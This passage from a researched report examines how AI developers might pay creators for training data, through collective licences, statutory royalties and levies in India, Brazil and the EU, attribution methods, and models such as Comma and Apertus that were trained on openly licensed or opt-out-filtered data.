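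In an example with invented numbers, Scout earns $1 million in a month and owes the collective 20 per cent, or $200,000. The collective keeps a tenth for its costs and shares the remaining $180,000 according to points. It gives 1 point for an article used to check a fact and 4 points for text displayed with a credit. If the month's answers generate 900,000 points, each point is worth 20 cents. A publisher whose articles are used to check facts in 1,000 answers gets $200, and one whose credited text appears in 1,000 answers gets $800. What the journalists receive depends on their contracts with those publishers.

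Publishers can learn the collective's rules, but Google hasn't explained the amounts it pays in its pilot with about 100 websites. The pilot pays a site when its pages shape Google's AI answers, but not when a page merely confirms a fact. *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one site earns more than $1 million a year, while several smaller ones have received less than $1,000 over several months.

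SPUR, a coalition that the BBC, *The Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, *The Telegraph* and Sky News founded in February 2026, takes a looser approach. It wants common standards for AI licences but doesn't sell licences itself. Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*, reports that more than 40 new members had joined by October. The Reuters Institute notes that members can still make their own deals, so a developer could therefore sign the largest ones separately.

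Estimates of what collective licensing could earn vary widely. Mather Economics, a firm that advises publishers, forecasts 15 to 35 per cent of AI companies' revenue, according to Guaglione. In Media and the Machine's *5 Takeaways from the AI Content Licensing Deals I'm Tracking*, Kelly had earlier estimated the whole market at $816 million a year. Mather calculated what publishers might get, but a developer that can train for free under fair use has little reason to pay that much.

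A voluntary collective can't make a developer negotiate. Denmark's publishers tried to bargain with OpenAI through a joint body, DPCMO. DPCMO says OpenAI declined to negotiate seriously and then refused to join talks with a government-appointed mediator. In February 2026, DPCMO announced that it was taking the company to court.

### Who is left out?

According to a count Purcell cites, AI companies have committed about $3 billion to some 50 publisher deals since 2023, mostly with a few dozen global brands. He thinks a mid-sized independent publisher could expect a few hundred thousand dollars a year at best, and that AI companies aren't approaching publishers of that size. Kelly believes mid-sized publishers are in the worst position, because large publishers have lawyers and small ones mainly want chatbots to mention them. Location also matters. Indian publishers told a Delhi court in January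 2025 that OpenAI had made deals with news companies in other countries but none in India.

The cost of negotiating explains much of this. News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025) gives 10 per cent as an example of an agent's fee. On an archive worth $25, that is $2.50, less than it would cost to have someone read the contract. A collective can include such an archive at little cost, but the archive would still earn little.

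Joining a scheme doesn't guarantee income either. By June 2025, more than 500 publications had signed up with ProRata, a start-up that promises them half the revenue from its AI search engine. As far as Kelly knew in September 2026, ProRata hadn't yet paid them.

Large developers gain an advantage from direct deals. OpenAI accounts for 24 of the 91 deals in Kelly's June count, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta. Meta can afford a flat $50 million a year for News Corp's articles, but a start-up with $20 million in revenue can't, even though non-exclusive terms let it ask for the same articles. A fee based on revenue, like Yahoo's, is fairer to small developers.

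Marketplaces that let publishers set a price for each use could also help, though large technology companies have a strong position there too. Microsoft runs one, and its own Copilot assistant was the first buyer. Brookings notes that most independent marketplaces depend on venture capital, so the large technology companies they are meant to protect publishers from could end up buying them.

### Did the authors agree?

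HarperCollins asked its authors for permission to license their books for AI training, but academic publishers mostly didn't. When Informa's deal with Microsoft became public in 2024, scholars who had published with Taylor & Francis, which Informa owns, complained that nobody had told them about it or let them opt out. Wiley confirmed that its authors couldn't opt out either. Both publishers said they would pay royalties under existing contracts, most of which were signed before publishers began licensing books for AI training. Relying on these contracts may be lawful, but they are poor evidence that the authors consented to this use.

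Staff journalists usually have even less say. Their employer can keep the whole fee unless a contract, a union agreement or the law gives the journalists a share. *Le Monde* is an exception and gives its journalists a quarter of this income. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for text written by Reddit's users, who get none of the money.

An opt-in copyright rule wouldn't by itself change this, because the developer would need permission from whoever holds the rights. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, reports that the paper makes the same point about licences sold after an owner opts out under EU law. An author who wants control over training on her work has to keep that right when she signs with her publisher, which may be hard without an agent.

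## Could a law pay creators without asking each of them?

Yes, and many countries already have laws that pay musicians for radio play, or creators for copies people make at home, without anyone seeking permission for each use. A similar law for AI training could cover the owners that voluntary collectives leave out, including those nobody can find. India has the most detailed proposal, which would take away the right to refuse, though other designs would keep it. Under any of these designs, a novelist's earnings would depend mainly on how the law divided the money.

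### Four designs

Under an extended collective licence, an organisation that represents many authors of one kind of work negotiates terms with a developer. The law then extends the deal to authors who never joined. They get paid like members and can withdraw their works. The Nordic countries have used these licences since the 1960s, at first for broadcasting, and Norway's National Library uses one to put Norwegian books online. The rejected Google Books settlement would have done something similar without legislation.

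For AI training, an extended licence would be an opt-out rule with payment. If the novelist did nothing, the developer could train on her book and would owe her a share. But developers could refuse to sign, as they can with a voluntary collective. Spain's culture ministry drafted a decree allowing such licences for AI in November 2024 and withdrew it about two months later, after creators objected. SpicyIP's *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026) mentions an informal Spanish survey in which authors preferred not to have their works licensed to AI developers at all.

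A statutory licence goes further, because the law itself grants the permission and a legislature, regulator or tribunal sets the rate. The novelist can't stop a developer from using her book, but the developer has to pay for it.

A levy is a charge on a product or service, such as a blank tape or a chatbot subscription, that raises money for creators. It need not affect the right to refuse, because a country could charge a levy whether it allows all training or lets owners opt out.

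The fourth design gives authors a right to payment that they can't sign away. An author can sell the power to authorise a use of her work and still be entitled to payment for that use. Taylor & Francis could still license its scholars' books to Microsoft without asking them, but a collective licensing organisation would collect the scholars' payment directly from Microsoft.

| Design | Who can refuse training? | Who sets the price? | Who gets the money? |
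|---|---|---|---|
| Extended collective licence | Any owner, by withdrawing | The organisation and the developer | Members and non-members |
| Statutory licence | Nobody | A public body | Owners, sometimes with a fixed share for authors |
| Levy | Depends on the copyright rule that goes with it | A public body | Owners, or a fund for creators generally |
| Unwaivable payment right | Whoever holds the exclusive rights | Usually negotiation | Authors and performers personally |

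### What radio and home taping showed

In the United States, internet and satellite radio services can play recordings under a statutory licence. The non-profit SoundExchange collects the royalties. The law gives half to the owner of the recording, usually a record company, 45 per cent to the featured performers and 5 per cent to session musicians and backing singers. Performers get their share directly, even if they have signed away their rights, which is good evidence that a law can pay creators despite an unfavourable contract. But radio services report which recordings they play, while a language model contains no such record of the works it was trained on.

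Rates set by law can also go out of date. In 1909 Congress let companies copy songs onto piano rolls and records for two cents a copy, and it didn't raise the rate for almost 70 years.

Private-copying levies began in West Germany because nobody could enforce the copyright ban on home taping. In 1964, the country's highest civil court refused to make sellers of tape recorders report who had bought them, because checking what people did at home would invade their privacy. The next year, parliament allowed private copying and put a levy on the recorders. Many European countries now charge similar levies on phones, computers or storage.

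These levies raise money without anyone having to trace copies, but they also charge people who copy nothing. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Spain couldn't charge its levy indiscriminately, including on equipment that businesses bought for purposes other than private copying. Spain then replaced the levy with a payment from the state budget, which cut the annual total from about €115 million to €5 million. The Court rejected that scheme too, and Spain brought the levy back in 2017. When creators can't refuse a use, their income from it depends heavily on whoever sets the payment.

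New technology can also reduce the copying a levy covers. In October 2025 an Advocate General concluded that songs and films saved for offline use in a streaming app fall outside the private-copying exception, according to Digital Policy Alert's *offline streaming copies do not fall within the private copying exception*. A levy on chatbot subscriptions could similarly cover less AI use if people came to use AI mainly through free models or inside other products.

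### India's mandatory licence

In December 2025 a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) proposed a statutory licence for all AI training. Under DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed and would pay royalties, and owners could not withhold their works. Most of the technology companies the committee consulted wanted a mining exception with no payment, while the content companies unanimously wanted voluntary licences.

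The committee thought voluntary licences impractical because the internet may contain work by a billion owners. It rejected an opt-out partly because it would leave small creators unprotected, and partly because, if many owners opted out, the training data would have gaps and models would be more biased. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and recommended an opt-out.

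Developers would pay a percentage of their revenue from AI systems trained on copyrighted works. The European Commission IP Helpdesk (2025) explains that a developer would owe royalties only once it commercialised its system, which would spare a start-up that had not yet sold anything. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and courts could review it. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* notes that the plan also includes royalties for past training.

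A new non-profit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money. Its members would be copyright organisations, one for each class of work, such as music or books. Each would pay its own members and any other owner who had registered works for this purpose. The novelist wouldn't have to join one of these organisations, but she would have to register her memoir. An abandoned blog would probably earn nothing, because its owner wouldn't know to register it.

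Global revenue is hard to defend as the base. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, asks in its *Response to Working Paper* (2026) why Indian owners should share in sales to customers elsewhere. If 50 countries each took 1 per cent of global revenue, developers would owe half their revenue. CCIA also warns that developers might leave Indian material out of their models to avoid the charge. Charging a percentage of sales in India instead would largely avoid both problems, especially if the charge applied regardless of what the model had trained on.

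The proposal has made little visible progress. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that a second paper, due by February, still wasn't ready.

Meanwhile, a court has weakened the plan's legal basis. On 24 July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI an interim order against OpenAI over training on its articles. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the judge provisionally found OpenAI's training to be fair dealing, an Indian exception to copyright, and thought that needing licences from many sources would make language models "economically unviable". *No news content for AI-training without licences*, a 2026 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, warns developers not to misread an interim order. But if the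 final judgment agrees with it, Indian developers will need no licence for similar training, and parliament would have to charge them for something the law already lets them do for free.

### Brazil's bill

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would let copyright owners forbid commercial developers to use their works and would make developers pay for the works they did use. Owners would negotiate payment individually or collectively, and the amount would take account of the developer's size. Research institutions, libraries and some other non-commercial users would be exempt. *Creators Celebrate Brazil's Senate Approval of AI Bill*, from CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, quotes a supporter who calls the text a future international benchmark.

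Brazil's bill addresses creators' claims to be asked and to be paid, but it leaves most of the negotiating problem unsolved. It would make it harder for companies to avoid the rules by training abroad. Brazil's copyright secretary told the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Congress, in September 2025 that foreign companies must respect Brazilian law if they want to sell there.

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has not passed the AI bill. Interspace Music's *Brazil's AI Bill Would Let Rightsholders Block Training Data*, a music company's blog post, says the committee handling it had not met since November 2025. In July, the Brazilian bar institute's *Indicação 76/2026* (2026) discussed the possibility that deputies would delete the copyright section, and The Rio Times also expects pressure to amend it.

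### Charging for output instead of training

Martin Senftleben, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, proposes a levy on AI output. Companies would pay it if they offered systems that can produce text, pictures or music that could replace human work. Collective licensing organisations would use the money to support human authors and artists, for example through grants and social funds. Nobody would have to find out which works a model had learned from.

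Unlike a licence, which pays creators for copying, Senftleben's levy compensates them for competition from AI. A company would therefore owe it even if it had trained only on licensed work, or had trained its model in Virginia and sold subscriptions in Amsterdam. An illustrator could benefit even if no crawler had copied her pictures. The levy addresses the complaint about lost work better than a copyright licence does, but it would poorly serve someone who wants payment for her own book.

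Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) welcomes India's proposal to charge for deploying AI models instead of requiring permission to train them, but criticises it for paying only copyright owners. Creative Commons wants a levy to pay for a general fund supporting open information, with no individual right to payment. That might suit Wikipedia, whose contributors already allow free reuse but need someone to maintain the site. Professional novelists would have reason to object if a charge justified by their losses went mostly to other people.

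Copyright organisations already spend some of their income collectively. According to the Society of Audiovisual Authors, Advocate General Szpunar has advised the EU's Court of Justice that members of these organisations may choose to spend certain deductions on people who are not rights holders.

### Treaties and European courts

The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, lets countries set the conditions for broadcasting and for recording songs, so long as authors get equitable remuneration. It has no such rule for AI training, so a statutory licence would probably have to pass the three-step test. Payment helps with the third step, which forbids unreasonable prejudice to the owner's interests. It may not help with the second, which forbids conflict with normal exploitation. The report of the 1967 conference that wrote the test into the Convention used photocopying as an example.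 It suggested that companies might make a fairly large number of copies if they paid, but that a very large number would fail the second step whatever they paid.

Owners can argue that a compulsory rate fails the second step of the three-step test by destroying the market for training licences. Brazil's copyright secretary thinks even a text and data mining exception fails two of the three steps. But if Szpunar is right that unpaid training passes the test in Europe, paid training should pass more easily.

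India's registration requirement raises a separate problem, because the Berne Convention doesn't allow countries to make foreign authors' rights depend on formalities. Even if registration merely tells the collective whom to pay, as the government could argue, an author in Lagos who had never heard of the scheme would receive no royalty and couldn't refuse the use of her work.

EU law puts further limits on compulsory payment. Italy requires online services to negotiate with press publishers over the use of their articles, and a regulator can set the payment if they disagree. Meta challenged the system. On 12 May 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a right to payment is lawful if the payment is in return for permission (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-797/23*). Publishers must be able to refuse permission or give it free, and a service that doesn't use their articles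 can't be made to pay. The Court also accepted rules that require services to hand over the data needed to calculate a price and forbid them from making articles less visible during negotiations. Rosati (2026), in *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law*, describes the ruling as approval with caveats. An Italian court must still check whether the law meets the conditions.

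The judgment makes it difficult for an EU country to impose an Indian-style licence on press publishers, because publishers would lose the power to refuse. It doesn't rule out every scheme that pays owners without asking them. Private-copying levies compensate owners for a use that an exception already permits, and EU lawmakers could try to attach a similar payment to the exception for text and data mining.

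Belgium gives authors and performers a right to payment that they can't waive. Wolters Kluwer's *Additional Remuneration Rights for Online Streaming on Reference to the CJEU* explains that this right arises when they transfer their rights to a producer and covers streaming services such as Netflix and platforms such as YouTube. Technology companies and record labels challenged it in *Streamz*. The European Copyright Society's *The Validity of the Residual Right of Remuneration* argues that such rights are lawful.

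Advocate General Szpunar agreed in principle on 19 November 2026 but found some of the Belgian rules contrary to EU law. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), creators must remain free to allow a use without payment, and the law must prevent companies from paying twice for the same use. Platforms such as YouTube would owe money only for works they have permission to show. The right to payment also can't prevent organisations from granting one licence for several countries. The Court has not yet ruled.

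A similar right for AI would help the Taylor & Francis scholars, because Microsoft licensed their books. It would not help authors whose works a developer copied under an exception, unless the law also required payment for that copying. The limit on national rules that obstruct wider licences also matters, because developers usually train one model for customers everywhere.

### What one novel would earn

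Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing. A royalty of 1 per cent would produce $170 million for the quarter. Suppose that Anthropic's training set contains 15 trillion tokens and each token earns the same amount. A novel of 130,000 tokens, or nearly 100,000 words, would earn:

$170 million × 130,000 ÷ 15 trillion = about $1.47

If the whole sum were split equally among 500,000 books, each book would receive $340. The table also includes a rule that gives a tenth of the money to books and the rest to news, music, pictures and other work.

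| Rule for dividing one quarter's royalties | Novel's share at 1 per cent of revenue | Novel's share at 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amount per token | $1.47 | $4.42 |
| A tenth to books, in equal shares | $34 | $102 |
| Everything to books, in equal shares | $340 | $1,020 |

These figures are before deducting the collective's costs and any share for the publisher. Tripling the rate matters much less than changing the rule for dividing the money. To earn $340 under the per-token rule, the novelist would need a royalty of about 231 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law & Regulation's *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* similarly argues that royalties in India might be split among millions of creators, leaving each with an insignificant sum.

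CCIA warns that paying for each registered work would encourage people to register junk. If every title earned an equal share and someone added 10,000 machine-written booklets to the 500,000 books, each title would earn about $333 and that person would collect $3.3 million. The collective would need rules about which works qualify, such as a minimum number of sales or library loans. Britain already pays authors based on a sample of library loans, and it limits each author to £6,600 a year so that bestsellers don't take most of the money.

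### Can software trace a model's debts?

A fairer division might pay for each work according to what it contributed to the model. The obvious way to measure a work's contribution is to train the model again without that work and see how much changes. This is expensive and can give the wrong answer. If two textbooks explain the same chemistry, leaving out either one changes little, so both would earn almost nothing even though the model needed one of them.

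The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids this by averaging what a work adds to every possible combination of the other works. Jiachen Wang and colleagues proposed dividing AI royalties this way in 2024. An exact calculation would require training a model on each combination, and just 30 owners produce more than a billion combinations, so any real scheme would have to approximate the values.

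Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. They estimate how much more likely a particular answer would become if a particular work had counted slightly more in training:

influence ≈ g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(work)

Each g describes how the weights would have to change to make that text more probable. H⁻¹ adjusts for how changes in different weights interact. The score is high when learning from the work moves the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more probable.

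Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method in 2023 to models with up to 52 billion weights and found that influence was usually spread over many training passages. In 2024, Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google found that the passages with the most influence on a model's factual answer often didn't contain the fact, and that ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that did. A law that paid for "contribution" would therefore have to specify whether it covered the passages that shaped an answer or the ones that support it.

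These methods aren't reliable enough to divide hundreds of millions of dollars among the owners of a general training set. Developers would also have to run them or give an auditor access to the model and its data. They may work better for a limited catalogue of songs, which is the premise of STIM's licence for AI music. Use is easier to track with retrieval, because the system can record each article it fetches.

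### Creators who want a veto

Many creators don't want a law that pays them but removes their right to refuse. Daniel Kibblesmith, who turned down $2,500 for a three-year licence, would be no happier to receive $1.47 a quarter without a choice. Arul George Scaria, an Indian law professor, says India's plan takes away authors' control without adequate legal or economic reasons. He expects big music labels and publishers to get most of the benefit. Reddy (2026), in *Takshashila Policy Advisory*, doubts that one body could set a fair rate or that the royalties would reach creators. Reddy prefers an opt-out, with commercial licences for private datasets.

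A compulsory rate can also lower what owners get from voluntary deals. No developer would offer News Corp $50 million a year for training rights if the law let it have them for a small share of a common fund. CCIA makes this argument against the Indian plan, though its members would pay the higher prices in voluntary deals. The loss would fall mainly on large publishers, since most small ones have no such deals.

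An extended collective licence addresses much of this, because authors can withdraw and publishers can still make their own deals. It also fits what most British writers told ALCS they would accept. Its weakness is that it still treats silence as agreement. Authors who believe that nobody should train on their books without their permission will reject it, however much it pays.

### Developers who say nothing is owed

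CCIA argues that training extracts patterns and facts, which copyright has never covered, so a compulsory royalty would charge developers for reading public information. It adds that no major jurisdiction has adopted one. Scaria partly agrees. A radio station that plays a song without permission infringes copyright, so a statutory licence gives it permission it needs. If training doesn't infringe, a developer would be paying for permission it doesn't need, and he thinks the government should then call the charge an AI tax and share the proceeds more widely.

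This is a strong objection to calling the charge a licence, but it doesn't show that the charge would be wrong. Governments tax plenty of lawful activities, but they would need a reason to tax this one to benefit creators, and economists disagree about whether there is one. DPIIT describes an argument from the think tank Bruegel that royalties would only transfer windfall profits to copyright owners, since people wrote the existing books without expecting money from AI. By contrast, a study commissioned by the recording industry argues that AI music will take sales from musicians, who will then create less, and that models need a supply of new work.

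The answer depends on whether creators will produce less or worse work without the payment. DPIIT cites research that found 30 per cent fewer postings for writing jobs and 17 per cent fewer for image-making jobs on an online freelance marketplace after generative AI arrived. These figures are evidence of lost commissions on that marketplace, but they don't show how many novels or songs people will stop making. Scaria notes that the committee offers no evidence of a shortage in any industry.

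## Can capable models be built from permitted data alone?

A developer that trains only on permitted data can avoid most disputes about fair use, opt-outs and compulsory payment. Several groups have built useful models this way. Their language models match older models of the same size but fall well short of the best current ones, partly because there is far less permitted text to train on. The amount of permitted text depends on what counts as permission.

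### Degrees of permission

| Kind of data | Who has agreed? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public domain | Nobody needs to, because copyright has expired or never applied | Nineteenth-century novels |
| Open licence | The owner lets anyone reuse the work, on conditions | Wikipedia |
| Paid licence | The owner lets a particular developer use the work | HarperCollins books licensed to Microsoft |
| Individual consent | Each person has agreed to a stated use of their data | Sony's FHIBE photographs |
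| Web data with opt-outs removed | Nobody, but the website has not objected | The Swiss model Apertus |

Removing the works of people who opted out would not satisfy an opt-in rule, because it still treats silence as permission. Open licences are a less obvious problem. Most allow reuse in any medium, including ones not yet invented, but someone who chose such a licence in 2010 probably wasn't thinking of AI training. An open licence also covers only copyright, so if the novelist released her memoir under one, her sister would still not have consented to the use of her personal information.

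### Training on openly licensed text

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough test of open text. They collected 7.6 terabytes of text and code from 30 sources, including scientific papers, patents, court decisions, Wikipedia and old books. They accepted only public domain works and works whose licences let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose, which excludes works under "non-commercial" licences.

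Removing duplicates and poor material left 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens, so training a model on a trillion tokens required repeating many of the sources six times.

The first experiment compared datasets by training identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on the Common Pile averaged 40.8 per cent across seven tests. Three earlier openly licensed collections scored between 36.2 and 37.6, and FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, scored 43.7. Since every model had the same amount of training, the gap of about three points between FineWeb and the Common Pile comes from differences in the text. The Common Pile model did well on academic questions but poorly on everyday situations, probably because few people put open licences on blogs about hobbies or sport.

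The researchers then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion weights each. The table compares them with models of similar size trained on unlicensed text. The average covers eleven tests, and the coding test allows ten attempts at each problem.

| Model | Training tokens | Average | Academic knowledge | Everyday situations | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
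| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

This is good evidence that a developer using permitted text can match one using unlicensed text if both train for the same length of time. It is much weaker evidence about current models. Qwen3 had at least 18 times as much training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead comes from unlicensed data.

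The main alternative to the Common Pile is Common Corpus, which is about the same size but covers more languages and so has much less English. According to *Common Corpus* (2025), the project had support from the French culture ministry, Mozilla and others. The model trained on Common Corpus got one of the three lower scores in the small-model comparison, though those tests were in English.

### Web text without the opt-outs

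Apertus, from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, is much larger. Its two models have 8 billion and 70 billion weights and were trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025).

The team applied opt-outs retroactively. They listed the million English websites and the million non-English websites that supplied the most text, and downloaded each site's robots.txt file in January 2025. If the file blocked AI crawlers, they deleted the site's pages from archives going back to 2013. This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the non-English tokens. If they couldn't get a site's file, they kept its pages.

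To limit memorisation, the team also had the training software skip a random selection of tokens when correcting the model's predictions, so the model never learns a whole passage word for word. In the team's tests, this prevented exact recall even of passages the model had seen 128 times.

A successor that also handles images and sound came out in October 2026. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report that the smaller model outscores comparable fully open models on knowledge tests and follows instructions better than every model they compared it with, including some with secret training data. But they acknowledge that fully open models in general still trail models with secret training data.

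Outside assessments are less favorable. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports more than four million downloads but finds that weaknesses on key tasks limit the model's competitiveness. Heise's *Apertus tested* had noted that the first version could not compete with the best models of its time. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss academy of engineering sciences (SATW), also places Apertus far behind its competitors but points out that they had disproportionately more money. Apertus is therefore poor evidence of how much respecting opt-outs reduces a model's capability, because a better-funded team using the same data might have done much better.

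Its image data shows how much the size of a dataset depends on the treatment of sites whose preferences are unknown. For one large set of web pages with pictures, the team considered keeping only sites in its database of robots.txt files, which would have discarded about 96 per cent of the set. The team instead removed only sites known to refuse, and lost about 2 per cent. Even the stricter rule would not have established real consent, since it required only that the team had checked a site's robots.txt file.

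Other European projects combine free and paid material. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes the open part of the training data for a Dutch model, whose developers also use text licensed specifically for it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, which was trained mostly on openly available data and partly on Genios, a commercially licensed collection. Genios makes up only 1.3 per cent of the tokens in the first phase, but its inclusion means the model does not meet a proposed European definition of open-source AI, which requires developers to be able to share all their training data. Paying for permission can therefore make a model harder for outsiders to inspect.

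A developer can avoid copyright almost completely by using old books. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918, with a record of the rights in each document. The models are useful to historians, but their training text contains nothing about the last hundred years.

### What do the opted-out websites contribute?

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of opt-outs by training two models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. One used a full collection of educational web pages, and the other used the same collection without the websites that refused AI crawlers in January 2025. The filter removed 8 per cent of the tokens.

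Across ten general tests, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 per cent and the filtered one 42.8, so there was no meaningful loss. The researchers then removed all 1,158 news publishers on a public list, whether or not they had opted out, and the average was 42.6. The filtered model did worse on questions about facts from tables and lists, and on false claims written to mislead.

To study particular subjects, the researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion filtered tokens and continued its training with or without the largest opted-out websites on each subject.

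| Websites added back | Amount of text | Test | Score without them | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten news sites | 1 billion tokens | News facts | 65.1 | 64.6 |
| Nine medical sites | 10 billion tokens | Biomedical research | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Six maths and science sites | 1.4 billion tokens | School and college science | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Only the medical websites made a clear difference. They also raised the score on a separate test of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. The medical group contained about ten times as much text as the news group, so the amount of text may matter as well as the subject. In a shorter training run, the same websites did not improve the biomedical score.

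The losses are small partly because copies of opted-out text on other websites stay in the training set. Before filtering, 0.354 per cent of the documents shared a 50-token passage with a *New York Times* article, and afterwards 0.267 per cent did, a drop of only about a quarter. The experiment measures the loss from obeying robots.txt, which is probably smaller than the loss from leaving out everything that the objecting publishers own.

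### Pictures, video and music

Image generators seem to need less data than language models. In 2023 Aaron Gokaslan and colleagues trained CommonCanvas on about 70 million photographs with Creative Commons licences, roughly 3 per cent as many images as Stable Diffusion 2 used. People who compared the results rated the largest CommonCanvas model about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2. But most of the photographs had no useful captions, so the team generated them with another AI model, which was trained on web images collected without permission.

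Companies with picture libraries can train on their own stock. In 2023 Getty Images launched a generator trained only on its library, and it shares revenue with contributors. The start-up Moonvalley released a video model in 2025 that it says was trained only on licensed footage. Licensed generators can therefore reach the market, but their makers have published few scores that would allow a fair comparison with unlicensed rivals. Lionsgate's experience with Runway suggests that one owner's films may not be enough to train a capable model.

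In music, Stability AI trained Stable Audio Open on about 486,000 openly licensed recordings. The company says the model is better at sound effects than at music and can't produce realistic singing. Most openly licensed recordings are sound effects and field recordings, so the model, like Comma, is weak at the kinds of material that are scarce in openly licensed data.

### Photographs taken with consent

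Open and paid licences don't show that the people in a picture agreed to its use. Sony AI tried to get that agreement for FHIBE, a dataset it released in November 2025. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people in 81 countries and territories. Sony's contractors asked people to submit photographs, explained what the dataset was for, obtained their written consent and paid them at least the local minimum wage. Participants also reported details such as their age, ancestry and pronouns. Sony painted out bystanders, who had not agreed to appear.

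Participants in Sony's FHIBE dataset can withdraw at any time, and Sony then removes their photographs. This is practical because the dataset is mainly for testing. After a withdrawal, researchers can delete the person's photographs and rerun the test, which is much easier than removing that person's influence from a trained model.

Sony's terms don't allow FHIBE to be used for general training, and the dataset is far too small for that. CommonPool, the scraped image collection in which auditors found passports and CVs, has 12.8 billion entries. At FHIBE's average of about five photographs per person, a consented dataset of that size would need about 2.5 billion participants. But a small dataset with reliable descriptions is enough to detect unequal treatment. Sony's researchers found that some systems were less accurate for people who use "she" and "her", and linked part of the difference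 to greater variety in their hairstyles.

### Permission that is not what it seems

Anyone can upload a work they don't own and label it as open. Kandpal and colleagues call this "license laundering", and they left out several large collections because they couldn't trust the labels. One was OpenAlex, a research paper index that Common Corpus does use. They also found that on many web pages with a Creative Commons notice, the licence covers only a photograph, so they checked the 1,000 largest websites by hand.

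A dataset's own licence can also be misleading. FineWeb's open licence covers only the compilation, and the people who wrote the web pages still own their text.

Licensing errors also spread when one dataset builds on another. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, found that a set of Tamil training examples was labelled as permitting commercial use, although it derived from Stanford's Alpaca data, whose licence forbids such use.

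An OpenAI model wrote most of Alpaca, so a model trained on Alpaca learns indirectly from works used without permission. Kandpal and colleagues excluded text written by language models, but Xu and colleagues did not, and Apertus 1.5 was trained partly on synthetic and machine-translated collections. The Agaram team used only models with downloadable weights to write the replies its model learned from. That avoids breaking the terms of companies like OpenAI, but it does little for authors, since many developers who release weights don't reveal their training data either.

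Adobe's image generator, Firefly, ran into both problems. Adobe promoted it at its 2023 release as commercially safe because the training images came from Adobe's stock library, openly licensed work and the public domain. Some photographers and illustrators who sold through the library objected that nobody had asked them. Adobe relied on broad contributor terms that many had accepted before image generators existed. It offered no way to opt out, and later paid contributors a bonus. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5 per cent of the training images were AI-generated images that contributors had uploaded to the library, some of them made with Midjourney. Adobe's licence for its training images is weak evidence that the artists behind them agreed to this use.

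Buyers who don't want to rely on a company's own claims can look for a certificate from Fairly Trained. Ed Newton-Rex founded this non-profit in January 2024 after leaving Stability AI over its view that training is fair use. To qualify, a developer must show that all its training data is in the public domain, under a suitable open licence, licensed from someone with the necessary rights, or owned by the developer. It must also check the rights in its data and keep records of what it used. Relying on fair use or on an opt-out doesn't qualify, so Apertus would not be certified.

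Fairly Trained reviews a written submission, so the certificate depends on the developer's honesty and the accuracy of its licences. The criteria cover copyright but not the privacy of people who appear in the data. They also accept a licence from whoever holds the rights, so a publisher could supply scholars' books without consulting the scholars. The first certified language model, KL3M, came from a legal technology company that relied heavily on government and legal documents. In Kandpal and colleagues' comparison of small models, the one trained on the KL3M dataset scored lowest, so strict standards can produce data that is safe to use but too narrow for a general chatbot.

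### What would an opt-in rule cost?

Obeying robots.txt currently removes 4 to 8 per cent of web text, with little measurable loss in model performance outside medicine. Developers have no good technical excuse for ignoring it, although the loss would grow if many more websites refused crawling.

An opt-in rule would leave far less training data. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl archives for openly licensed pages and found 58 gigabytes of usable English text, or about 15 billion tokens. That is a thousandth of Apertus's training set. A more thorough search would find more, but probably not enough to change this conclusion. Even the Common Pile, which combines this text with other sources, has only 460 billion tokens, about 1.4 per cent of the 32 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4.

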